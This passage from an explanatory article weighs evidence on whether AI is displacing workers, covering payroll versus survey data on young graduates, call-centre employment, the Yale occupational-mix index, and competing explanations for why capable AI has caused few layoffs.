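Compared with the US as a whole, ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study, adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But it also cites Census Bureau research that found broadly similar patterns in government records.

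Unemployment among recent graduates has not risen as the payroll data might suggest. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study June to August 2026. They found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The recent graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

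Both results can be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hotel counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the payroll count of young programmers. The graduate is worse off and the software company saves money, but unemployment does not rise. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's data, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

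### Studies that compare firms, workers and occupations

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and accounting. It uses data on who uses the chatbots, while the Stanford study infers exposure from job titles.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also mislead. If every accounting firm recruits fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, including firms that haven't bought any AI yet, the study would find no difference between adopters and the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this problem, and also that firms choose whether to adopt. A firm may both buy AI and hire people because it is growing.

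Anthropic's researchers found slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no rise in unemployment there relative to other occupations. Both can be true because unemployment is counted by previous occupation, and people who have never worked don't have one. The hiring evidence is tentative and concerns people aged 22–25, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

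The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its index measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers and carers rose from 10% to 12%, the index would be 2%. In 2025 the lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before the release.

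This is evidence against large-scale displacement by 2025. But the index can't detect changes in who holds the jobs within an occupation. If software companies replaced 10,000 junior developers with 10,000 experienced ones, the index wouldn't change.

### Call centres

Customer service is a useful place to look for displacement because the work is mostly separate conversations, and companies such as Klarna and Salesforce have already handed many of them to AI. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

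The Philippine industry association said that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That figure includes other office work done by the business process firms. Employment can grow in the Philippines while it falls worldwide if companies move work there from more expensive countries. A European company that closes its own call centre may have passed some conversations to AI and others to people in Manila, and job totals can't show how many went to each.

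The worldwide fall in employment in this occupation is modest, given that AI agents can often do the work without help. Still, it shows that employment can decline in an occupation suited to AI agents while national totals remain healthy. Chatbots spread during the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show how many of the lost jobs they replaced.

### Why capable AI has led to so few layoffs

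Researchers and banks have offered several explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Job losses wait for a recession | Exposed jobs fall sharply in the next downturn and don't return in the recovery |
| Jobs are bundles of tasks that are hard to split | Losses mostly affect jobs with easily separated tasks, in good times and bad |
| Organisations change slowly | Losses build up over years, starting at firms that have reorganised their work |
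| Demand grows and new tasks appear | Output and employment rise together in exposed occupations |
| Firms cut by hiring less | Junior recruitment falls first, while layoffs stay low |

Goldman Sachs bases its recession forecast on the history of routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Lichtenberg reports that these jobs' share of US employment fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. The research behind the bank's 9% estimate also found that automation disrupts employment little in a healthy economy and much more in a slowdown.

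Managers may find it easier to cut jobs when sales are falling, and leave them unfilled when sales recover, than to dismiss people during a good year. But four recessions are a small sample, and the one in 2020 had a very unusual cause. Goldman also forecasts economic growth of 2.4% for 2027 and no recession, so if it is right, the explanation may go untested for some time. If AI is causing the widening gap for young workers, the gap suggests that at least some job losses have happened without a downturn.

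Garicano, Li and Wu's explanation depends on the job rather than the economic cycle. Chicago Booth Review notes that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, but radiologists also check findings against the patient's history, explain the results and sign the report. If this bundle of tasks protects their jobs, a recession alone shouldn't make them much easier to replace. Call-centre work should shrink sooner, because a company can separate simple questions from difficult ones and send only the simple ones to AI.

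The theory doesn't by itself explain why young developers lost jobs while older ones gained them. Junior jobs may be weaker bundles. A company may ask a new developer to write small pieces of code following someone else's plan, while an experienced developer also decides what to build and is responsible if it fails. AI could then take over most of the junior's job but only part of the senior's.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread like other "normal" technologies. With Rishi Bommasani, they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. Narayanan compares AI to the crane, which took over the heavy lifting while people still put up the building. On this view, a much better model shouldn't cause a sudden wave of layoffs, because companies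 still need time to change procedures, contracts and responsibilities.

The lack of a wave of layoffs in 2026 supports forecasts of gradual replacement. The steady growth of the employment gap for young workers doesn't show whether firms cut hiring slowly or suddenly. If firms stopped hiring 22–25-year-olds in a single month, the number they employ would still fall gradually for years as people left or turned 26.

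Smith suggests that AI may be creating enough work to make up for what it displaces. Software developers, for example, now write less code themselves but spend more time deciding what AI should write, checking its code and fitting it into products. In August 2026, their share of the US labour force was close to a record high.

This fits the growth explanation well for the occupation as a whole but poorly for people trying to enter it. Smith also argues that AI may be supporting employment, since tariffs and war should have reduced it. Another possible explanation is lower immigration, which leaves employers with fewer people to choose from. High employment alone is not enough to tell which of these matters most.

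The idea that firms cut staff by hiring less has the most direct support in the payroll records, but it doesn't explain most of the slow hiring in the US. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at all ages, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. AI can plausibly explain only the extra fall among young people in exposed jobs. The other explanations could also be true, since a bank could take years to reorganise, stop recruiting juniors in the meantime, and lay off experienced staff in the next recession.

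### Why losses can show up before new jobs

Early statistics could also make AI's long-run effect on jobs look worse than it will be. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that existing firms can save labour with AI almost at once, because they already have products and customers. A new firm has to develop a product, test it and find buyers before it hires many people. Job losses therefore show up in payroll statistics promptly, years before much of the new work does.

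The evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million. By 1998, firms started since 1978 employed 42% of payroll workers. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms fell behind early and new firms seemed to catch up later. The early losses are clear, but the estimate of the later catch-up is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

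The researchers then built a model of AI's effect on paid working hours. If firms could use a big improvement in AI immediately, hours would drop by 4.6% before recovering. If its use spread over seven years, hours would dip by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. A quarter of a percent of US payrolls is around 400,000 jobs. Over several years, a loss of that size would be hard to notice among ordinary monthly changes and revisions.

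Esposito and Zhang found that, through the first quarter of 2026, neither job losses nor job creation varied with an industry's exposure to language models. Their model predicts this if adoption is slow, but the result would be the same if AI had no effect on employment. Both work for micro1, an AI company, which gives them an interest in finding little harm to jobs.

The main Stanford sample follows firms that existed throughout the period, so it leaves out jobs at companies that AI has helped to start. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues has the same gap. Recent studies have found 10–20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a company, but they count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never employ anyone.
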